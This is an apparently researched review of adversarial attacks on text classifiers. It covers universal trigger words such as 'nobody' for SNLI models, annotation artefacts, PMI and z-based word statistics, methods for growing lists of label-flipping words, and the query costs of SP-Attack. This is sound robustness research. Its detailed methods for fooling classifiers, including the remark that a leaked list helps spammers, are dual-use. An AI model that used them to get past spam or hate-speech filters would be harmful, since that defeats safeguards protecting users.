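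The search doesn't need that data if the attacker has the trained model. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) first constructed artificial texts called class impressions. They started with a sequence such as "the the the" and used gradients to replace its words until the classifier became highly confident in one label. For a sentiment classifier, the positive texts consisted of words like "energizes", "captivating" and "enthrall". The SNLI texts made no sense to a human reader. Singla and colleagues then ran the trigger search on these texts, using 400 of them for SNLI instead of 9,000 real examples.

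The search without data recovered "nobody" as a trigger, which cut accuracy on entailment to 0.06% for ESIM and 0.18% for DA. The classifier's parameters are therefore enough to identify the word without any real sentence pairs. On film reviews, triggers from the ordinary search and the search without data both reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. These triggers included "useless", although Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary.

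Some words transfer between models less reliably than others. In the same experiments, "whatsoever" reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailment to 0.6% but DA's only to 43%. "Orangutan" reduced ESIM's accuracy on neutral pairs to 12% and DA's to 75%.

In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) tested single-word triggers on ELECTRA-small, a later model with the same architecture as BERT. They generated the triggers using ESIM and compared them with random words from SNLI.

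| Correct label | No added word | Random words | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.23% | 71.20% | 25.78% |
| Neutral | 86.70% | 83.98% | 25.76% |
| Contradiction | 91.06% | 91.57% | 83.63% |

The triggers worked less well than on the older networks but still did serious damage, and the order of the labels stayed the same. On entailment pairs, random words, used as a control, lowered accuracy by 19 points and the triggers by 64, so almost a third of the damage might come from adding any word at all. Most of the pairs that random words flipped became neutral, perhaps because an unrelated word can look like a detail that the premise doesn't support. On neutral pairs, random words lowered accuracy by less than three points and the triggers by 61, so the choice of word accounts for nearly all of that drop.

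Triggers found on another model can also work on BERT, though their effect varies. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, used a text generator to find phrases that sound more like ordinary English, such as "combined energy efficiency". Phrases that worked on an older sentiment network lowered BERT's accuracy by 51 points on negative reviews but only 14 on positive ones. Because these triggers were phrases, the result doesn't show how well single words transfer to BERT.

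### How annotators' habits gave "nobody" its power

SNLI's creators gave crowd workers a premise, usually a photo caption, and asked them to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the workers' shortcuts had left clues to the labels, which researchers call annotation artefacts.

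Workers could easily contradict a caption by negating it, which explains the power of "nobody", "no" and "never". They could also say that the people in it were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the frequency of "cat" in contradictions to the many photos of dogs. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a plausible detail, such as a purpose or an adjective. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, turning "dog" into "animal" or "beach" into "outdoors".

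The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their example paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

To measure how much these clues revealed, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. They then split the test pairs into those this classifier got right and those it got wrong. ESIM, which reads both the premise and the hypothesis, scored 92.6% on the first group and 71.3% on the second. ESIM had evidently learned more than the clues, but they probably contributed to its overall score of 85.8%.

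Similar patterns appear in other datasets. *IndoNLI* (2021) reports that negation words were the three strongest clues to contradiction when non-experts wrote the Indonesian sentences, but only one of the top three when experts wrote them under a different procedure. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) found fewer such clues when workers started from two similar sentences instead of a single premise, though the resulting pairs shared so many words that the overlap could become a clue.

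Hypotheses written by language models have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could predict their labels without the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on those from other language models than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share patterns that are less common in human writing.

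Negation words still affect models trained on SNLI. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model given only the hypotheses relied on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to predict contradiction.

### Measuring the link between a word and a label

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance:

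PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This is the same as log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]. Verma and Agarwal report that 96% of the SNLI examples containing "nobody" are contradictions. About a third of all examples have that label, so with natural logarithms

PMI(nobody, contradiction) = log (0.96 / 0.333) ≈ 1.06

A word with no link to any label has a PMI of zero. The maximum for three equally common labels is log 3, or about 1.10, so "nobody" predicts one label almost perfectly.

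This measure ranks rare words too high. A word that appears only three times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of 1.10 and outranks "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of each word with each label. The rare word's share of contradictions then becomes 103/303, or 34%, and its PMI drops to about 0.02. For a word with 960 contradictions in 1,000 appearances, the share becomes 1,060/1,300, or 82%, and the PMI falls only to 0.89.

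Wallace and colleagues used the same ranking to test whether artefacts explain their triggers. "Nobody" had the highest PMI for contradiction of any word in SNLI, and "sleeping" ranked in the 99.99th percentile. They then tried high-PMI words as triggers without a gradient search. "No", "tv" and "naked" reduced DA's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.46% to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, respectively. Anyone with the training data can therefore find very damaging words by counting, before running the classifier.

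PMI doesn't explain every trigger. The search selected "adoptive" as one of the words to push predictions towards neutral, but its PMI with that label was only in the 27th percentile. The film review trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is also hard to explain with PMI. Song and colleagues found that its words appeared an average of 14 times in the training data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. A classifier has little evidence about such rare words, and their embeddings may push its predictions in a direction that no consistent pattern in the labels supports.

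For AG and MR, the link between artefacts and κ is plausible but less well established. Xu and colleagues infer it from words like "Linux" and from the removal test. They don't compare κ with PMI, a comparison that would show how much of the ranking one could predict from the training data alone.

### Why contradictions rarely flip

Wallace and colleagues suggest that SNLI classifiers favour entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. A fixed trigger can't increase that overlap for every pair, so it has little power to produce entailment. This fits the results for DA, which almost never predicted entailment when a trigger was added to a contradiction pair. Overlap doesn't explain why DA didn't switch more of these pairs to neutral.

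Verma and Agarwal propose that contradictions contain more words that give the label away, so an added word must outweigh more evidence. This may contribute in some pairs, but it can't be the full explanation. Gururangan and colleagues found that the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction appear in at most 6.2% of contradiction hypotheses, yet more than 80% of ELECTRA's predictions stayed the same under the attack.

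Singla and colleagues offer nearly the opposite explanation, that a label is more robust when it has fewer artefacts. This is hard to reconcile with the effects of "nobody", "no" and "never". It may help to distinguish the label a prediction starts with from the label it changes to. Strong clues for contradiction make it easy to change other pairs' labels to contradiction, but changing a pair's label from contradiction requires strong clues for another label.

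Longer triggers can provide more evidence. Song and colleagues reduced ESIM's accuracy on contradictions from 79.83% to 26.78% by adding eight words. The label's resistance to single words therefore does not extend to all triggers, and a classifier that passes a single-word test may still fail against a phrase.

### When is a correlation a problem?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that no single word should reveal the label in a task meant to test language understanding. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any one feature of the text, such as the presence of a particular word:

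p(y | word) = 1 / (number of labels)

The main example is "amazing", which appears mostly in positive film reviews but can also appear in negative ones, as in "amazing that anyone paid for this". If "amazing" predicts the label in a dataset, a model can score well without showing that it can take in the whole sentence, as a competent reader does.

Gardner and colleagues use a statistical test to find words that break this rule. If a word appears n times and a share p̂ of those appearances have a given label, then

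z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected without any bias, one third for SNLI. They test 28,000 words at once and set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, which works out to a z of about 5. The following invented words show how the result differs from unsmoothed PMI:

| Appearances | Share with one label | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.10 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 1.06 | 42.0 |
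| 50,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 12.6 |

The first word has the highest PMI but appears too rarely to count as evidence. The third has a PMI near zero, but it appears slightly more often with one label, and that difference is very unlikely to be chance. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, perhaps because workers often added purposes to their neutral hypotheses.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues model an annotator who starts with balanced examples but discards a fraction r of those that pair the word with one of two labels. This leaves 1 − r examples with that label for every one with the other, so the favoured label's share is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.2, that share is about 56% however large the dataset becomes, and z would reach 5 after about 2,000 appearances of the word.

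To test whether such words affect models, Gardner and colleagues gave them inputs containing only one word, as either the premise or the hypothesis. For an ALBERT classifier trained on SNLI, words with high z raised the average probability of their associated label by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction, compared with low-z words. On a smaller dataset, RTE, the difference for RoBERTa was only 2.2 points. These inputs are unlike any real sentence pair, so the effect in normal text could differ.

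A high z also doesn't mean high power. Because z combines the strength of a correlation with the amount of evidence for it, a common word that correlates only slightly with a label can have a high z but may never flip a decision. The test is better for auditing a dataset than for choosing words to attack with.

Some words are real evidence for the label. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants accurate predictions about film reviews. They also found that some strong correlations in a grammar task reflected real rules of English. Gururangan and colleagues point out that a dog is an animal, so removing every example with that clue could stop a model from learning a valid inference.

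The objection is even stronger for news topics. "Linux" is a good reason to suspect that a story is about technology, and a classifier that ignored it would be less accurate. The fault is that the classifier gives the word too much weight when everything else in the story points to sport. A test of correlation in the training data can't detect that fault, because it doesn't measure how the classifier combines the word with other clues.

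### Separating meaningful words from coincidental ones

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses matching, a method from causal inference, to distinguish words that affect the label from words that only correlate with it. The paper's example is "Spielberg", which correlates with positive reviews although the name expresses no opinion. The method finds sentences with similar contexts, with and without the word, and checks whether their labels differ.

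Suppose eight out of ten sentences with "Spielberg" are positive. If eight of their ten closest matches without the name are positive too, the name's estimated effect is zero, and the other words probably explain the correlation. If nine out of ten sentences with "wonderful" are positive but only four of their ten matches are, the estimated effect of "wonderful" is 0.5.

Wang and Culotta feed estimates of this kind into a second classifier, which learns from a small set of hand-labelled words to separate genuine correlations from spurious ones. They tested the approach on sentiment and toxicity datasets. When they used its results to choose which words a text classifier could rely on, the text classifier became more accurate on the texts that spurious correlations affected most.

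The matching estimate will be wrong if the matched contexts differ in some way that the similarity measure misses, and a rare word may have too few sentences to match. Matching also compares the labels that people gave to real texts, so it doesn't measure how a classifier responds, as deletion and replacement do.

Whether matching marks a word as spurious or genuine doesn't show how much power the word should have. Stories about Linux would probably match other technology stories, so matching would find little effect and mark "Linux" as spurious, even though the word is a good clue to the topic. "Nobody" might count as genuine, since "nobody is outside" and "a man is outside" have different relations to the same photo caption. Yet in SNLI classifiers "nobody" overrides almost everything else in a pair, which is far too much power even for a word with a legitimate effect on the label.

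## How is a short list extended to related words?

Most of the strongest words for BERT on AG concern technology, so a tester who has confirmed that "Linux" flips the classifier's decision on many stories has good reason to try other computing words next. The linear estimate behind EUBA gives a more general reason to expect words related to a strong word to be strong too.

### What closeness guarantees

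EUBA's score u(w, k) estimates the log probability of the correct label when word w stands in position k. For two words a and b in the same position, everything except their embeddings cancels out:

|u(a, k) − u(b, k)| = |g_k · (e_a − e_b)| ≤ ‖g_k‖ × ‖e_a − e_b‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The inequality holds because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The scores of two words therefore differ by at most the gradient's length times the distance between their embeddings.

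In the earlier example, the gradient was (2, −1), which has a length of 2.24, and the word at (−1, 0.5) had a score of −2.6. With two labels, the decision flips when the log probability drops below log 0.5, or about −0.7. The word's score is 1.9 below that threshold, so any word within a distance of 1.9/2.24 ≈ 0.85 of it is also predicted to flip the decision.

Distant words can be just as strong, and searching near known words will miss them. For example, a word at (2, 6.5) is 6.7 away but has the same score, because the difference between the two embeddings is at right angles to the gradient.

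The bound also applies only to the estimate, not the classifier's actual response, and it is weaker when the gradient is long. This is a particular problem with opposites. "Good" and "bad" may have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences, but a sentiment classifier has to respond strongly to the remaining difference.

Finally, the distance must come from the classifier's own embeddings, so someone with black-box access has to use public word vectors instead, such as GloVe, which is built from how often words occur near each other. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) describes an attack on classifiers whose embeddings started out as GloVe vectors, so the public distances should still be informative. The attacker trains a substitute model and uses it to score how strongly each word suggests the target label. The attacker then replaces a word with whichever of its nearest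 GloVe neighbours scores highest.

### Where related words come from

Most methods for finding related words were designed to replace a word already in the text without changing its meaning, so for them an antonym is a serious error. Extending a list instead involves finding words related to the inserted word, so an antonym wastes at most one test. It may even help, since the opposite of a word that turns positive reviews negative might turn negative reviews positive, increasing the list's coverage.

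The simplest source of related words is a list of nearest neighbours in an embedding space, but these lists mix synonyms with opposites. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) explains why and offers a correction.

| Word | Nearest neighbours in GloVe | After counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
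| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Counter-fitting adjusts existing vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties:

cost = Σ over antonyms of max(0, 1 − d′) + Σ over synonyms of d′ + Σ over old neighbours of max(0, d′ − d)

Here d is the distance between two words before the adjustment and d′ the distance after it, both measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between the words' vectors. The first sum pushes antonyms apart until they are at right angles, the second pulls synonyms together, and the third penalizes moving former neighbours apart. With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. The correlation between GloVe's similarity scores and human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

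The correction also separated some pairs that were on neither list, such as "happiness" and "luck", which the vectors had wrongly treated as near-synonyms. It failed to separate "groom" from "bride" or "dinner" from "breakfast". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), which introduced a successor called Attract-Repel, points out that counter-fitting moves listed synonyms and antonyms without taking into account how they relate to other words.

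TextFooler takes its synonyms from counter-fitted vectors. Each word has only one vector, whatever its sense, so TextFooler's typical error is to choose a synonym for the wrong sense. Garg and Ramakrishnan warn that such a method might replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor", and in one attack TextFooler replaced the verb "offers" with "citations". When Li and colleagues added a language model to reject synonyms that didn't fit the sentence, TextFooler's success rate on AG fell from 56.1% to 23.1%.

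For news topics, the uncorrected neighbours may be the better choice. "East" and "west" have opposite meanings but probably suggest much the same topics.

Thesauri avoid most antonyms because people compiled them by meaning. WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms. HowNet labels more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes, and two words count as substitutes if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, compared both with embedding neighbours that a language model had filtered. WordNet had no synonym for "pie". The embedding method suggested "tart" and "cake" but also "shoemaker". HowNet produced more than 60 words, including "cake", "pizza" and "ham", as well as less helpful suggestions such as "break".

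The number of candidates made a large difference. The table shows results for attacks on a BERT classifier using short film reviews from SST-2. All the attacks used the same search algorithm and could change several words.

| Source of substitutes | Average number per word | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and language model | 3.27 | 74.4% |
| WordNet | 3.08 | 80.9% |
| HowNet | 10.97 | 91.2% |

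Loosening the limits on embedding distance and fluency also produces more candidates. With a different search algorithm, looser limits raised the embedding method's success rate from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of edited reviews that human readers judged to have kept their original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

When WordNet fails, it usually returns nothing, especially for proper nouns. This is a serious gap for AG, where nouns, including the proper noun "Linux", dominate the ranking. HowNet usually errs by returning words of the same kind with different meanings, such as "ham" for "pie". This matters less when extending a list, because each suggested word is tested separately.

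Masked language models propose words for a particular slot in a sentence. BAE takes BERT's 50 likeliest words and discards those with a different part of speech or too low a sentence similarity. CLARE keeps every word whose probability in the slot and sentence similarity both exceed set limits. To extend a list, a tester could hide "Linux" in many stories that contain it and count which words the model proposes most often. Using many stories matters because many unrelated words may fit a single slot. For "The company moved its servers to ___", the model could propose "Windows" but also "Europe".

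BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, sometimes lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy less than TextFooler did. On MR, BAE left the classifier with an accuracy of 44%, compared with 31% for TextFooler, although BAE did slightly better against two older networks. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT may not change a BERT classifier's internal representations much, because both models started from the same parameters. If so, a different language model would be a better source of candidates.

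### A loop for growing the list

These sources fit into a general scheme for expanding a list:

1. Start with words whose κ is already known to be high.
2. Collect related words from one or more sources, leaving out any that have already had a test.
3. Measure each new word's κ on a fixed sample of texts.
4. Keep the words above a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat with the words just kept, until a round adds nothing useful.

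None of the papers above tests this complete loop, so its benefits are unproven. An invented example, with a threshold of 30%, shows how it would work.

| Round | Starting from | New words and their κ | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linux | Unix 44%, server 35%, penguin 8% | Unix, server |
| 2 | Unix, server | kernel 33%, waiter 6% | kernel |
| 3 | kernel | popcorn 5% | none |

The loop ends with four words after testing six new ones. "Penguin", "waiter" and "popcorn" are related to the words that suggested them, but only through the Linux mascot or another sense of the word. The measurements remove these words, but they can't supply a word that nobody proposed. "Striker" might have a κ of 38% and still never be tested, because no computing word leads to it. The loop therefore needs starting words for every label.

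Measuring the words takes the most computation. Trying one word in every position of 1,000 film reviews, at 32 words each, takes up to 32,000 runs of the classifier. EUBA would need about 12.2 million runs for the same sample, enough to test some 380 words this way. Ten neighbours for each of 50 words could give more than 380 candidates, though many would be duplicates. A first screening on 100 reviews would need a tenth as many runs, but a κ of 30% would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The tester should measure the words that pass again on fresh texts, since some will have passed by luck.

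Someone with white-box access gains less from the loop, because EUBA already considers the whole vocabulary and can find strong words that have no strong neighbours. The loop is more useful with black-box access, or for words outside the classifier's vocabulary.

### Did Xu's team search for related words?

Chandler describes a very similar loop. He says Xu used large language models to search for words closely related to the powerful ones, "and so on", which allowed an overall ranking.

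The preprint by Xu and colleagues does not extend a short list to related words. EUBA scores the whole vocabulary by gradient, and its second phase reuses words that flipped earlier sentences, but it does not select words by their relation in meaning to other strong words.

In the abstract of the journal version, Xu and colleagues present ρ, SP-Attack and the retraining method, but don't mention a search for related words. Xu does mention a language model in the thesis abstract, but as a defence that replaces the important words in a text before the classifier processes it.

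The preprint is the better source on how the team produced its ranking, because it gives the formulas and pseudocode. Chandler may have been paraphrasing the gradient method, which tends to give similar scores to words with similar embeddings, even though it doesn't search for related words. Or he may have been describing work that the preprint leaves out.

### Lists from label frequencies

Xu and colleagues do have another way of finding words, which depends only on counts in the training data. For each label y, they define a set of words that are much more frequent under some other label:

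T(y) = {t : max over y′ ≠ y of log freq(t, y′) − log freq(t, y) > 1}

where freq(t, y) is the frequency of word t in training texts with label y. With natural logarithms, the word must be at least 2.7 times as frequent under the other label. Suppose "striker" occurs 300 times in sports stories and 20 times in business stories. The difference is log 15, or about 2.7, so "striker" belongs to T(business). A word with counts of 300 and 150 has a difference of only 0.7 and stays out unless it is far more common under a third label.

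When the labels are equally common, this difference equals the word's PMI with y′ minus its PMI with y. T(y) therefore has the same weakness as unsmoothed PMI, which can give rare words extreme scores. For example, a word that occurs once in a sports story and never in a business story has an infinite difference, and the published formula sets no minimum count to exclude it.

The set can include words that have no column in the flip matrix because they are outside the classifier's vocabulary, such as a product name that BERT splits into several fragments. Xu and colleagues use T(y) to create training examples, but it could also supply starting words for the loop, including some for every label. Each word would still need a κ measurement, because membership in the set shows only that the word is linked to a label.

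### Replacement rules that transfer between models

A list can also consist of word pairs. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for rules of the form "if the correct label is z, replace w with ŵ". They worked with 63 classifiers, from small networks that take individual characters as input to BERT and related models.

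To score the rules, they averaged the outputs of six of these models. For every training text, they tried replacing each word with its WordNet synonyms of the same part of speech. A rule's score is the average, over all the texts where it applies, of

(fall in the correct label's score) + (total rise in the other labels' scores)

If a replacement lowers the "positive" score from 1.2 to 0.7 and raises the "negative" score from 0.8 to 1.0, that text contributes 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 to the rule's score. To attack a new text, the method applies the highest-scoring rules first and changes up to 30% of the words, without querying the target classifier.

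Yuan and colleagues compared these rules with a second set that used only PMI, and with PWWS, an attack that queries the target to choose synonyms. The table gives success rates.

| Target | Dataset | Rules from models | Rules from PMI | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models | AG | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% |
| All 63 models | MR | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% |
| BERT | AG | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% |
| BERT | MR | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% |

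PWWS needed an average of 176 queries per text on AG and 98 on MR across all models, while the rules needed none. Counting words came fairly close to using the models' outputs on MR but was much less effective on AG. The 63 target models probably include the six used to find the rules, which would slightly inflate the rules' results. But in a separate test on SNLI, rules of this kind succeeded on 68% to 74% of pairs against three models that were not used to find them, about as often as TextFooler.

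These figures come from tests that allowed many changes per text, so they don't measure the effect of changing a single word. But some rules could flip a decision on their own. For example, changing "cut" to "contract" in a story about NASA's budget made all 63 models choose the wrong label.

Replacement rules also differ from κ because their effect depends on the word they remove. On MR, one rule for negative reviews replaces "toilet" with "bathroom". The two words mean nearly the same thing, but in the training data "toilet" is associated with negative reviews and "bathroom" with positive ones. Extending a list by meaning alone is therefore risky, since a close synonym of a strong word can push the classifier the other way.

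Some published rules change a sentence's meaning. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) collected word replacements that worked on one classifier to try on others. Its rules include changing "good" to "fantastic" before a noun, which is usually harmless, and changing "first" to "second", which can make a true sentence false.

Rules and lists transfer better between some models than others. Yuan and colleagues found that the way a model splits text into units affected transfer most, ahead of its architecture, embeddings and size. On the AG news dataset, adversarial examples built against LSTMs, an older type of network, fooled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, while examples built against one BERT-family model fooled another 39.6% of the time. A tester who has to build a list on a substitute model should therefore choose one from the target's family, if that is known.

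## How much work does a short word list save in adversarial testing?

An attack that can change several words has an enormous number of possible edits to choose from. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the count for a text of W words, each with T possible substitutes:

(T + 1)^W − 1

Each word can stay the same or become any of its T substitutes, and subtracting 1 excludes the unchanged text. A 32-word review with 50 substitutes per word has about 4 × 10⁵⁴ edited versions. Each extra word multiplies the total by 51.

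An attack that replaces exactly one word in a W-word review with a word from a list of M words has only W × M candidates. A 32-word review and a 50-word list give 1,600 candidates, and each extra word in the review adds 50.

Most of this reduction comes from allowing only one change. Swapping one word for a synonym also gives 1,600 options if each of 32 words has 50 synonyms. The list provides 1,600 better candidates, because its words have already flipped the classifier's decisions on many other texts.

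Practical attacks don't search the whole space. TextFooler tries one deletion and up to 50 synonyms per word, so it needs at most about 1,630 queries for the same review. We therefore have to measure the work a list saves by comparing the number of queries that attacks actually use.

### From a list to an attack

SP-Attack, the single-word attack by Xu and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Estimate κ for the whole vocabulary with EUBA and keep the 50 highest-κ words.
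2. Put each of these words in every position of the text, which gives a pool of W × 50 candidates.
3. Draw candidates from the pool and run the classifier on them, until 50 have flipped the label or the pool is empty.
4. Score the successful candidates and output the best one.

The score for an edited text x′ is

3 × cos(x′, x) − 20 × PPL(x′)/PPL(x)

The first term is the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity between the edited text and the original. PPL stands for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, so more fluent texts have a lower perplexity. Here is how the score would compare two invented candidates:

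| Candidate | Similarity | Perplexity ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1.30 | 2.85 − 26.0 = −23.15 |
| B | 0.82 | 1.20 | 2.46 − 24.0 = −21.54 |

SP-Attack would choose B, although A is much closer to the original. With these weights, a 0.1 gain in similarity counts as much as a 0.015 drop in the perplexity ratio, so fluency will decide most choices. The published procedure has no step that removes candidates below the 0.8 similarity limit before scoring, so the attack could output a fluent edit with a similarity of 0.78 and fail, even though a valid one was available.

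On MR, SP-Attack used an average of 470 queries per review, probably many of them to collect alternatives to choose from. Suppose 170 of a review's 1,600 candidates flip the label. Testing candidates in random order would take about 470 queries on average to find 50 that flip it, but only about nine to find the first. A tester who only wants to know whether the classifier can fail on a text could stop after the first flip.

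Once the list exists, the attack needs to see only the classifier's labels. TextFooler also needs the probabilities, which some services don't return.

### Success rates against three other attacks

Xu and colleagues attacked up to 1,000 test sentences per dataset. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed in brackets by the rate when only one-word changes count. The two rates are the same for SP-Attack.

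| Classifier | Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | CLARE | SP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG | 65.2% (11.1%) | 19.3% (6.9%) | 84.4% (32.6%) | 82.7% |
| BERT | MR | 72.4% (35.6%) | 41.3% (27.5%) | 90.0% (59.6%) | 93.5% |
| BERT | SST2 | 63.6% (28.8%) | 42.8% (29.4%) | 87.5% (57.6%) | 82.1% |
| BERT | HATE | 57.2% (33.9%) | 37.9% (31.1%) | 83.6% (49.0%) | 92.1% |
| distilBERT | AG | 73.1% (13.4%) | 21.6% (7.9%) | 88.1% (30.3%) | 89.9% |
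| distilBERT | MR | 70.4% (35.5%) | 44.8% (31.4%) | 89.8% (63.9%) | 73.2% |
| distilBERT | SST2 | 68.9% (32.1%) | 45.4% (30.0%) | 88.2% (59.6%) | 85.1% |
| distilBERT | HATE | 59.8% (33.7%) | 37.5% (29.6%) | 85.9% (48.1%) | 94.2% |

SP-Attack beats CLARE, the next best method, by 9 to 60 points on one-word changes. The comparison gives SP-Attack an advantage, because only SP-Attack uses all its queries on single words.

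A harder test compares SP-Attack with the other attacks when they can change as many words as they like. SP-Attack still beats TextFooler and BAE in all eight cases, but it beats CLARE in only four. The differences on AG are under two points in either direction, too small to mean much with samples of this size. SP-Attack does best on hate speech, where it leads by more than eight points, but it trails by almost 17 on film reviews with distilBERT. When the classifier is RoBERTa, it loses to CLARE on three of the four datasets, including by 20 points on SST2.

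These successes don't seem to come from accepting worse sentences. When Xu and colleagues applied the same similarity and perplexity limits to all the attacks on BERT, SP-Attack did about as well as the others or better on AG and MR. Human raters also found its edits at least as close in meaning to the originals as the other attacks' edits.

### When the list pays for itself

CLARE used an average of 1,460 queries per review on MR, so SP-Attack's 470 saves 990 per review, or about two thirds. But estimating κ first takes 12,242 queries for every sentence in the sample. If the sample has n sentences, the number of reviews a tester must attack before the savings cover that cost is

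N = n × 12,242 / (1,460 − 470) ≈ 12.4 × n

If the list comes from the 1,000 training sentences that Xu and colleagues use to measure ρ, the estimate takes 12.2 million queries and N is about 12,400. MR has only about 10,000 reviews in its training and test sets combined, so a tester could attack the entire dataset and still not save any queries overall. A test on 1,000 reviews would take about 12.7 million queries with the list and 1.5 million with CLARE. The claim that SP-Attack is much more efficient than conventional attacks therefore holds only if the list is used on many texts or someone else has already built it.

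A short word list can save work overall. A tester who wants to know a classifier's ρ has to run EUBA anyway, and gets the list as a by-product. A company that checks a stream of new messages may pass 12,400 texts quickly. A spammer who receives a leaked list saves queries from the first message.

The result also depends on which attack the list replaces. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler used an average of 166 queries per text on MR and 357 on AG against their own BERT classifiers. The first figure is already lower than SP-Attack's 470, so on MR a list would never pay for itself in queries compared with TextFooler. It would have to justify its cost by flipping more reviews or changing fewer words. (The two teams used different classifiers and acceptance rules, and their average lengths for MR differ, so a direct comparison could narrow the gap.)

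SP-Attack compares better with CLARE on longer texts. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, ran CLARE against a distilBERT classifier. It took 1,605 queries per successful attack on Rotten Tomatoes (another name for MR), close to the figure from Xu's team, and 8,113 on AG. SP-Attack's pool for a 43-word story has only 2,150 candidates, so it would save about 6,000 queries per story even if it tried them all. Nobody has reported whether estimating κ takes as many queries per sentence on AG as on MR. If it does, SP-Attack would save more queries than a sample of 1,000 uses after at most about 2,050 stories.

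### A cheaper list from fewer sentences

The obvious way to reduce the initial cost is to estimate κ on a smaller sample. The price is sampling error. If a word's true κ is 40%, the standard error of its measured value is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / n)

| Sentences in the sample | Queries to estimate κ | Attacked reviews to break even with CLARE | Standard error for κ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 million | 620 | 6.9 points |
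| 100 | 1.2 million | 1,240 | 4.9 points |
| 250 | 3.1 million | 3,090 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 12.2 million | 12,370 | 1.5 points |

The work of building the list is proportional to the number of sentences sampled, while the error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Cutting the sample from 1,000 sentences to 100 therefore reduces the work by a factor of ten and makes the error about three times larger.

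An error of 4.9 points matters more for a ranking than for a single word, because words whose κ is overestimated by chance move toward the top. Suppose 1,000 words have a true κ of 30%. With 100 sentences, each has about a 2% chance of measuring 40% or more, so around 20 would appear as strong as a word whose true κ is 40%, and they could push better words off a list of 50. With 1,000 sentences, practically none would measure that high.

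This mistake is tolerable in an attack, since a word that flips 30% of texts is still useful, but not in a report that names the classifier's most dangerous words, unless the tester measures the top-ranked words again on new sentences. A small sample also gives EUBA's second phase fewer earlier flips to learn from.

Counting words in the training data takes no queries, and it has produced damaging words for SNLI. If words chosen this way did nearly as well as the top 50 by κ on news or reviews, the millions of queries would add little benefit, but Xu and colleagues didn't run SP-Attack with such a list.

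### Better search instead of a list

A tester can also save queries by searching in a better order. Yoo and colleagues compared search methods using the same permitted edits for each, which many earlier papers had not done. The table shows results for BERT on MR, with substitutes from WordNet and from HowNet. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search method | WordNet: success | WordNet: queries | HowNet: success | HowNet: queries |
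|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.4% | 24 | 48.8% | 49 |
| Words in order of importance, by deletion | 54.0% | 40 | 53.6% | 59 |
| Greedy search | 59.4% | 69 | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, keeping 8 versions | 65.8% | 303 | 81.2% | 632 |
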